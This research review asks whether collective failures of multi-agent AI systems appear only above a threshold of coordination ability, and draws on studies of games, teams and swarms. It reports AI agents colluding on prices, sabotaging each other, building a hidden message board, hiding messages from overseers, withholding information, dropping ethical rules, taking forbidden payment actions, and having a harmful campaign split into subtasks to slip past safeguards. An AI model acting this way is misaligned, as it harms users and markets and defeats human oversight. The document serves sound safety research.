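# Do collective failures of AI agents appear only above a threshold of coordination ability?

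## What the threshold claim says and how it could be tested

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. When several agents share a market, a codebase or a project, they can interact to produce harmful outcomes that testing each agent alone would miss. Researchers have documented such collective failures, including price fixing and teams that lose track of rules each member would follow alone. It is much less clear how these failures depend on the agents' ability to coordinate. The threshold claim is that a group can fail in some ways only once its members coordinate well, so those failures should be absent among weak agents and appear among stronger ones.

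Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) point in opposite directions on whether collective failures appear only above a threshold of coordination ability. In one, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude agents into a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents had a private channel and explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round, so their skill at reaching agreement made the market worse. In the other, three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and sabotaged one another because they could not settle the conflict. More skill at reaching agreement would have made the codebase better. Nearly all runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

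### Agents and the groups they form

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. It plans, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, whether by sending messages or just by editing a shared file. Several copies of one model count as several agents, since each works from its own context. Verbs like "plan" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour here and don't imply inner intent.

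What counts as a failure depends on what the people who set up the agents wanted. In a team, agents take different roles and communicate in pursuit of one goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built two such teams, a consultancy and a software group, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Competitors, like the sellers in Anthropic's market, have separate goals, and customers benefit from their rivalry. Other agents should have no contact with each other, such as copies of a model that sit the same test in parallel. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in this way but set up a hidden message board during a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Passing a useful fact to a peer is therefore good work in a team, but it may be an offence between competitors and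 is always a breach between isolated agents.

### Coordination capability and its neighbours

Coordination capability is how well agents can divide work, share information, keep agreements and combine results when they try to. Performance in groups often does not track general capability, the all-round skill that ordinary benchmarks measure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model played a game in which each held information that the others needed. Sending it carried no penalty, and all the copies were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability (measured by a public chatbot ranking) and tasks completed was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight data points. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

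A low score in that game could come from inability or unwillingness, so Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, and agents only had to ask for what they lacked and submit finished work, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling. When the software made the requests and agents had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as a lack of propensity, meaning how often agents do something when they are able to and nobody has told them to. On this view, o3 could do the job but withheld what others needed, even under a general instruction to cooperate. The result for o3-mini is harder to explain this way. It answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary game, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when the software made the requests. Perhaps agents have trouble keeping up with so many automatic requests, in which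 case the condition measures more than willingness to help.

*PROVE* (2026), a paper on training agents out of collusion, gives a clearer example of propensity changing independently of ability. Ten models, used as released, colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes in one test environment. The model with the highest task success, Claude Opus 4.6, colluded in 82%. Training then reduced the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, which had been near the middle of the group, to 1% without changing its task success. A plot of collusion against skill before and after that training would therefore show a sharp drop that skill doesn't explain.

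Agents also need opportunity, meaning channels for reaching one another and permissions that let an agreement or an attack take effect. Closing the obvious channels removes only part of this opportunity, because models can sometimes coordinate without communicating. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models games that require players to do this, and the models often did as well as people or better.

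Two other variables are the number of agents and how they connect. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that these matter most. With the small model Llama 3B, changing only the order in which the agents acted changed approval rates by up to 59 percentage points, and the paper reports that such effects persist in larger models. If that holds generally, a curve of failure against skill shows only a small part of what determines failure.

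### The claim and its rivals

The threshold claim applies to one kind of failure at a time, with the task and the agents' propensities, channels, permissions and number held fixed. If *c* is the agents' coordination capability and *F(c)* is the group's failure rate minus that of a single agent of the same model, the claim is that *F(c)* is about zero below some level *c*\* and clearly positive above it. The claim can hold even if some capable groups don't fail, since their propensity may be low, and there is no reason to expect price fixing and sabotage to have the same *c*\*.

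A formula from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, helps to draw the alternatives. In the version that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply to AI, a system of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

This is an S-shaped curve, and *a* sets its steepness. We can apply it to collective failures by treating the failure as a task at which the group succeeds, such as fixing a price, and replacing θ with *c*. If *a* is small, the failure rate rises smoothly over many model generations. As *a* grows, the curve approaches a step, which is the strictest form of the threshold claim.

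A smooth rise and a jump therefore belong to the same family of curves, and which one appears in the data depends on how far apart the tested models are in coordination ability. The failure rate climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4/*a*. If two successive models fall on either side of that range, the results will show a jump even if the underlying curve is gradual.

Failures can also become less common as capability grows, if they are caused by clumsiness, or they can increase and then decrease. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model a rise and fall by multiplying a rising S-curve by a falling one. They use this for propensities, where both too little and too much are harmful (an investor can lose money by being reckless or by being too hesitant to act), but the same formula can be applied to capability. The fight over the codebase is a plausible example. Agents too weak to lock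 each other out would do little damage, somewhat more capable agents could do a lot, and even more capable ones could negotiate. Anthropic's runs would then cover only the range where failures decrease with capability. This is a conjecture, since nobody has reported the same experiment with agents too weak to fight.

### Data that could decide between them

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports strong evidence of group-level coordination among agents built on Llama 3.1 70B, and weak or mixed evidence with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Results from two models can't show whether coordination jumps at a threshold, rises steadily, or rises and later falls as models become more skilled. Distinguishing these patterns would require testing several models, closely spaced in skill, on the same task with the same tools and permissions.

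A test would also need to measure coordination ability, *c*, separately from the failure itself, or the argument would be circular. Model size is a poor proxy. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that scores among open-weight models do not rise steadily with the number of parameters, and that the same model can look different depending on the kind of coordination task. There may therefore be a separate *c* for each kind of joint work, rather than a single one to plot on the horizontal axis.

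The single-agent baseline needs more care than it usually gets, because a group uses far more computation than one agent working once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with data from an earlier study of debate, in which five agents answer a question and then discuss it. A single run averaged 67.0% accuracy and debate averaged 71.5%, but a majority vote among five answers with no discussion reached 74.7%. The gain over a single run came from asking five times, and discussion lowered accuracy by about three points. Failure counts have the same problem. If one agent goes wrong in 2% of runs, at least one of ten agents that never communicate will go wrong in about 18%. A test of ten interacting agents should therefore include ten independent agents as a baseline, as well as a single agent.

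Shen and colleagues come close to the right design for teams. The same model does the same twelve tasks as a single coding agent and as an organization, and the single agent gets extra iterations to make up for its larger workload. They score both business results and adherence to the developer's published rules on a scale from 0 to 1. A graded score can show a gradual decline that a yes-or-no count would miss until late. Scoring business results matters as much. They point out that a system that does nothing is trivially aligned, and a group too incompetent to finish the job will likewise look safe on any measure that records only harm.

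### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Whether coordination ability should help or hurt depends on the kind of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used classification, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share the same objectives. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to, as sellers in a market might.

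Miscoordination should become rarer as agents become more skilled, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and better reasoning about others to reduce it. But the agents' skills have to be compatible. In one of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, two models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After one was trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, they failed in 31 of 40, because each had become better at its own country's convention and the two conventions clashed.

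It is unclear whether conflict becomes more or less likely as agents become more able. Able agents can search more widely for a settlement and monitor whether the others keep to it. But many bargaining failures come from private information. Each side knows its own limits, has to guess the other's, and takes a risk by demanding more. Hammond and colleagues trace these failures to incentives and doubt that general advances will remove them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that the same skills can help or harm, since an agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. The paper still proposes, as a working hypothesis, that broad gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercion tend to cancel out when everybody has them. Even if this is true of welfare overall, it does little to help forecast any particular failure.

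The threshold claim looks most plausible for collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite tests of steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent text, in which GPT-2 showed no ability, GPT-3.5 got messages past an overseer 18% of the time and GPT-4 did so 26% of the time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise concludes that the potential for harmful collusion grows with capability. But the spread of rates in *PROVE* is a reason not to assume that agents that can collude will do so. Collusion also doesn't always require sophisticated agents. One study found that margins in markets with two sellers rose by 28% after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms far simpler than a language model, which Hammond and colleagues take as strong evidence of collusion. Any threshold for price fixing may therefore be so low that today's agents have always been above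 it.

Some failures don't fit the scheme well. The teams that Shen and colleagues studied met their business goals better than a single agent but followed the rules less well. That resembles collusion against the people who wrote the rules. In the transcripts, however, agents seem to have worked on narrow pieces of the task and dropped constraints that applied to the whole, which is closer to miscoordination. More skill could make this problem worse or fix it. Correlated failure, where many agents make the same mistake because they share a model or a situation, requires no coordination, so the threshold claim does not apply to it.

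### Why the shape matters to a forecaster

Suppose that this year's agents fail in 0.7% of runs and that next year's will be one unit higher in *c*. A test of a hundred runs on this year's agents then has about an even chance of recording no failures, whether the curve is gentle or steep. If it is gentle (*a* = 1), the midpoint is five units above this year's agents, and next year's will fail in 1.8% of runs. If it is steep (*a* = 10), the midpoint is only half a unit above, and next year's agents will fail in 99% of runs.

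If collective failures only became rarer as agents got better at coordinating, passing a test today would be a good sign for next year's agents too. But if failures first rise with coordination ability and then fall, a group can pass because it is too weak to do damage, so a forecaster has to know whether the agents are below or above the level where failures peak.

Field experience is even weaker evidence than a test, because agents' opportunities to coordinate also vary in the field. Reid and colleagues conclude from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that organisations run many agents but rarely connect them on purpose. If those companies have seen few collective failures, that may be due more to missing connections between agents than to limits on the agents' ability to coordinate, and a company can add connections without waiting for a new model.

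## How coordination capability is measured and how it has grown

Plotting collective failures against coordination capability requires a numerical measure of that capability. Researchers have tried to measure it using games, comparisons of teams with single agents, and large groups of agents working on shared code. Each measurement also depends on something besides coordination, such as willingness to help or the size of the budget.

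### A game in which helping is free

Yadav and colleagues designed their information game to test only cooperation, and o3 did worse in it than the weaker o3-mini. The software deals 100 pieces of information to ten agents. Each agent always has two open tasks, each task needs four specific pieces, and a public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 for it, so helping earns the helper nothing.

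The best policy is simple enough that we can estimate the maximum number of tasks agents can finish. An agent requests everything it lacks in one round, receives it before its next turn, and submits in the next round. Each agent can therefore finish two tasks every two rounds, so ten agents playing twenty rounds can finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A script that followed this policy averaged 204, because information spreads during the game and some later tasks require less waiting.

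The table shows each model's output as a percentage of that ceiling, averaged over five runs, in the ordinary game and under four changes to it.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
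| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

A low score suggests withholding when requests are automated, and bad asking or unsubmitted work when replies are automated. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers well but asks badly, and o3 does the reverse, so both do poorly in the ordinary game. The two scores have a correlation of about −0.17 across the eight models, so a model's skill at asking barely predicts how well it answers.

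Separate evidence also points to withholding by o3. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private notes that the agents wrote before acting, using keyword patterns for withholding, bargaining and putting one's own tasks first. About 39% of o3's notes matched, compared with none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market.

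For o3-mini, the evidence points to overload instead. Only 0.1% of its notes matched, and when the software made the requests, o3-mini submitted 61% of the tasks for which it already held every piece, down from 95% in the ordinary game. Failing to submit those tasks hurts o3-mini itself, so this can't be withholding from others. Workload may also have affected o3, which submitted 45% of its ready tasks in the ordinary game and all of them once it no longer had to reply.

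Yadav and colleagues then tried to repair the failures with an explicit protocol, which told agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit at once. It doubled GPT-5-mini's output, bringing it almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. The researchers conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and incentives help models that lack cooperation. The o3 result fits that conclusion, but the GPT-5-mini result fits less well. GPT-5-mini scored 95% when replies were automated, so it could already ask and submit, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol also tells agents to answer requests, so it may have affected cooperation as much as competence.

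Longer games mostly preserved the ranking of the models. The effect of doubling the number of agents to twenty is harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues report a steep fall in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, for instance from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But their figures for twenty agents are total output divided by 400, not the share of ready tasks submitted. When output is measured against the ceiling in both cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, while o3 did not change. DeepSeek-R1 lost about half of its share.

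### Teams compared with single agents

Developers usually want to know whether a team beats one agent at real work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure to find out. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on web research, financial analysis, planning in the video game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. (One model was no longer available for the last two.) Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

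- In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step pastes their answers together.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized team, the members debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets members message each other.

All systems had about the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per trial, so that a team couldn't win just by using more tokens.

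On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. Their members could study the news, the company's filings and its operations in parallel, and the orchestrator combined the findings. In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the success rate was 17% for independent teams, compared with 57% for a single agent. One agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and spent much of its budget on messages about steps that didn't need to be divided.

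Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a system's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general capability, the number of tools and the amount of messaging. The terms that describe the effect of adding agents are

0.040 · *N* − 0.236 · *P* · *N*,

where *N* stands for the logarithm of one plus the number of agents and *P* for the success rate of a single agent, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Extra agents improve the prediction as long as 0.040 − 0.236 · *P* is positive, which means *P* below 0.17. In ordinary units that is a success rate of about 45%. According to this rule, a team helps when one agent would succeed less than 45% of the time and hurts when it would succeed more often.

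The threshold estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exact, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.66 above it. Results from the same benchmark also tend to be similar, and after correcting for this, Kim and colleagues treat the −0.236 term as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. The positive coefficient on *P* alone remains after the correction, but it shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which isn't evidence that teams stop helping.

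The formula explains 37% of the variation in held-out results. A much simpler one, using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. So the measures of coordination, which were the novel part, add very little to the prediction. The full formula does better at ranking team structures, and correctly predicts the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

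Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Single agents failed in 53% of cases, independent teams in 63% and centralized teams in 54%. An orchestrator that checks the work seems to catch mistakes that an independent team lets through, but its effect on final results is far smaller than the amplification factors.

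*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in customer service. Agents followed a written policy while talking to simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a second agent that operated the database and a third that advised on policy. The study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations. A team could write up to four times as much as a single agent wrote in a conversation at the 75th percentile of length.

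The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. In two cases the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team should help, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without the limit on text, one of these teams matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the usual number of tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower.

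It is hard to say how far this reflects poor coordination. Conversations in which the team used up its allowance account for about three quarters of the loss. The orchestrator also had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, a handicap that had little to do with the models' skill. As a result, when it ordered a change to the database, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. Showing the orchestrator those descriptions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the fix. The study is therefore stronger evidence against this particular team than against the idea that such models can coordinate.

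It doesn't settle whether the benefit of a team shrinks as the single agent improves, either. The estimated slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68. Yang and Shi do show why a naive analysis would tend to find a decline. A team's gain is its own score minus the single agent's. If the single agent has a lucky run, its measured score goes up and the team's gain goes down by the same amount. When noise accounts for a share 1 − λ of the variance in single-agent scores and the true slope is β, the naive slope comes out at

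λβ − (1 − λ).

With no true relationship and 10% noise, the analysis would still produce a slope of −0.10. Yang and Shi avoided this by judging each model on the two companies left out of the comparison.

Even a real decline in the benefit of teams wouldn't mean that agents were getting worse at coordinating. Suppose a single agent's score rises from 40% to 80% and the score of a team of its copies rises from 60% to 85%. The team's advantage drops from 20 points to 5, even though the team scores much higher than before.

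Some recent models still gain from working in teams even when they score far above 45% alone. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% to 93.3%. Its failure rate fell by 44%, compared with 27% for Opus 4.8. The larger drop could reflect better coordination or just extra attempts.

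Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams of GPT 6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 with single agents on a programming benchmark. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for Sol at medium reasoning effort. Vals AI suggests that developers weigh using a team against letting one agent reason for longer.

### Swarms that share a codebase

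Anthropic studied how agents work together, which a success rate does not show, by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository and ran for twelve hours. Anthropic tested five models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic tracked two quantities. One is the fraction of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that the swarm merged into the main version. The other is code sharing, which measures how much an agent works on files that others also write. If *p* is the share of a file that the agent wrote, its score is

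Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*,

summed over all files. An agent that writes its files entirely alone scores 0, and an agent that writes a tenth of every file it touches scores 0.9. Anthropic reports the median agent in each swarm.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but could not combine the results. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them, since the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they proposed because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Agents that stay out of each other's files have few conflicts to resolve, so the merge rate can rise without the agents getting better at resolving them. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged most of its pull requests while also sharing a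 relatively large amount of code.

Staying out of one another's way isn't necessarily a weakness, since human programmers also divide software so that they can work separately. But it means the merge rate for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview doesn't measure how well they would handle a file that several agents had to edit. Another experiment, in which Anthropic staged a fight over a single program, comes closer to testing this because the agents had no way to divide the work.

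Anthropic also tried giving the agents fixed roles or making one of them chief executive. Neither made much difference, whereas in the information game a short protocol doubled one model's output. Telling agents exactly what to do in each turn may help more than telling them who is in charge. All the games the agents built were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human could follow, so a swarm can score well on merging and sharing code without making a game people would want to play.

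In a separate experiment, a swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents received identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a section of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

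Much of this advantage comes from the swarm's freedom to search more widely. About half of its findings lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had restricted the independent agents. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the cost per finding to be comparable. The two methods complement each other, since they had only 12 findings in common, and the swarm's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search. But the swarm could both communicate and choose where to look, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Running 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum would show how much the communication contributed.

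A swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 vulnerabilities, while a swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266. This gap can't be used to measure coordination, because a model that finds more vulnerabilities on its own will also find more in a group.

### Several abilities that rise unevenly

These measurements suggest that coordination capability consists of several abilities. In the information game, asking and answering varied almost independently. In the fantasy game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview divided the work well enough to avoid conflicts but showed little sign that they could work on the same code. Performance also depends on which model fills which role. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in centralized web research teams, those with a weak orchestrator and strong workers beat those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers in all three model families. With Anthropic's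 models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%.

Forecasting a failure therefore requires measuring the specific ability it depends on. Price fixing, for example, requires sellers to reach an agreement and keep to it, which neither merge rates nor the information game tests. A group can also stay ineffective until its weakest ability improves. In the information game, o3's poor handling of requests held it back.

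The studies give different impressions of whether these abilities grow smoothly. Kim and colleagues found that performance rose linearly with general capability across their nine models. They added a squared term to the formula to detect acceleration, and its coefficient was zero. But they measured success at whole tasks, and pooling six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work could hide a jump in any one skill.

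Anthropic's results look more abrupt. Merge rates improved sharply between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and groups of Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time at pooling scattered facts, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. With so few models tested, the rise could still be gradual, and the swarm experiments don't distinguish greater skill from greater willingness to cooperate.

As swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, the merge rate fell for all the models, but most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The gap between these older models and their successors therefore widened, and an experiment with only 10 agents would have made the same progress look more gradual.

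## Teams that lose ethical constraints when they divide work

A team of agents can outperform a single agent by ignoring rules that the single agent would have followed. This is a form of organizational misalignment, in which a team departs further from its developer's rules or its users' intentions than one agent of the same model does. Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this problem. They used Claude Opus 4.1 for their main experiments and repeated them with four other models, so the study is also a rough test of the threshold claim.

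### A consultancy and a software team

The consultancy writes business proposals for clients. Managers oversee the work, specialists analyse one area each, and interns do single jobs such as searching the web. They all communicate by email, and a communication director writes the final proposal. Shen and colleagues wrote ten client requests, modelling each on conduct that a US federal agency had formally alleged to be unlawful. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include lower-income households and minority communities who keep refinancing their loans. This request is based on a case in which Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

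The software team has a project manager, which splits each job into tickets, and coders, which write the program and approve one another's work. In one job, the team writes a program that recommends 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, but the false stories in the dataset tend to get more views. In the other, it writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so the program can save money by missing cases.

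Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it on new data and counting views and false articles, or costs and missed cases. For the proposals, they averaged grades from seven language models made by several companies. The ethics rubric has eight items adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Under the business rubric, proposals gain points for being concrete, fast and profitable, but lose points for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that declines the harmful part of a request therefore loses business points, so a higher business score doesn't always mean that a team worked more competently.

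The single agent received a list of the consultancy's roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on the bank's request, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed products that would improve customers' financial health. The team planned to find customers in low-income postcodes, steer them into repeated refinancing, and prepare documents to defend the bank against regulators.

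### Refusals and the human check

Across the ten client requests, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the ethics scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Refusals alone could have produced this gap, because a refusal gets nearly full marks for ethics and single agents refuse more often than teams. When Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that engaged with the request, the difference fell to 2.27 points, so refusals account for about 22% of the original gap. Excluding refusals may understate the problem, though. Teams refuse less partly because their willing members carry on without the unwilling ones, which is the effect under study.

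Language models might also give high scores to proposals that only sound cautious. To check this, Shen and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The language models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The correlation between human and model ratings was only moderate, at 0.57, and just one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely people would agree. Still, the gap appears in the human ratings too, and it barely shrinks when refusals are excluded.

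### How a constraint disappears

A team can lose ethical constraints when a manager divides the job, because each agent gets its own instructions and tends not to consider anything the manager left out of them. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering them. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a position paper, calls this constraint drift, in which a rule may still appear in the first prompt and the final report but no longer govern the action that matters.

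Objections then did not reach the final proposal. Agents working on narrow tasks ignored emails about ethics and later left the objectors out of their messages, so the communication director heard mostly from willing agents. Other agents saw a problem but added a caveat or a compliance step to the harmful plan instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness, since training agents to accommodate users may also make them accommodate each other.

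Reviewers didn't catch these failures either. In the software team, they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for ranking articles to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

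The clearest example comes from another run of the news task. The request allowed at most 5% of the recommended articles to be false. A single agent kept that target in its documentation and ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so a riskier article got a lower score. It still missed the target, with 20% false articles and 2.7 million views. The team's documentation promised to minimise misinformation but had loosened the target to 20%. Its code ranked articles by

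0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. The result was 88% false articles and 4.1 million views. One agent had written the documentation and another the code, and neither had seen the other's work. The formula would make sense for a list of articles that fact-checkers should look at first, so the coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. If so, a team that was better at combining its results would have caught the mistake.

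Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and with flat, hierarchical and other structures. Team size and structure had only small effects on the scores, while the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics had a much larger effect. Size and structure may have mattered little partly because every version had a communication director, so the final proposal always depended on what the other agents passed on.

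People can also exploit this division of work. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Safeguards that checked one subtask at a time did not detect that the subtasks were harmful together.

### Losing a rule and breaking it

Shen and colleagues inferred their mechanism from transcripts, which can't show how often a lost constraint leads to a violation. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured lost constraints and violations separately in 600 office tasks that involve no ethical dilemma. In one task, a user asks the agents to prepare a batch of payments but not to issue any until the user approves them. The agents have tools for both preparing and issuing payments.

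Across five models, single agents took a forbidden action in an average of 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal peers did so in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervisors restate the task for the agents that carry it out, the rate was 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97% compared with about 86% for the other two arrangements, so a higher completion rate came with more violations, as it did in the consultancy.

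A language model that graded the transcripts placed more than 70% of the lost constraints at the first handoff, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. But losing a constraint turned out to be quite different from breaking it. The table shows averages over the four kinds of hierarchy Xu and colleagues tested.

| Lead model | Worker model | Constraint lost or weakened (% of tasks) | Forbidden action taken (% of tasks) |
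|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.2 | 16.8 |

Sol, the strongest of these models, lost the user's restriction in almost half of the tasks, but its workers hardly ever took forbidden actions, apparently because they avoided them without a reminder. When Sol led workers running the weaker Nano, they took forbidden actions more than twice as often as they did under a Nano lead. This suggests that losing a restriction does harm when the workers are less likely to avoid forbidden actions on their own. A company that replaces expensive workers with cheap ones could therefore make a safe team unsafe without changing how the team coordinates.

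The Qwen teams, by contrast, took forbidden actions in nearly 17% of tasks, although the grader found a lost or weakened restriction in only about 1%. The grader missed about 17% of the losses that human raters found in a sample, which is far too few to explain the difference. Most of the workers who took forbidden actions seem to have received the restriction and broken it anyway. Better communication would not have stopped them, so lost constraints explain only part of why hierarchies take forbidden actions. Software that checked each action against the user's original request reduced violations in all the model combinations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

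Delegation can make agents more or less likely to complete harmful tasks, depending on the model. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then as a pair in which one copy could delegate to another. The share of tasks the agents fully completed rose from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rose for three other models and fell slightly for Kimi-K2.5.

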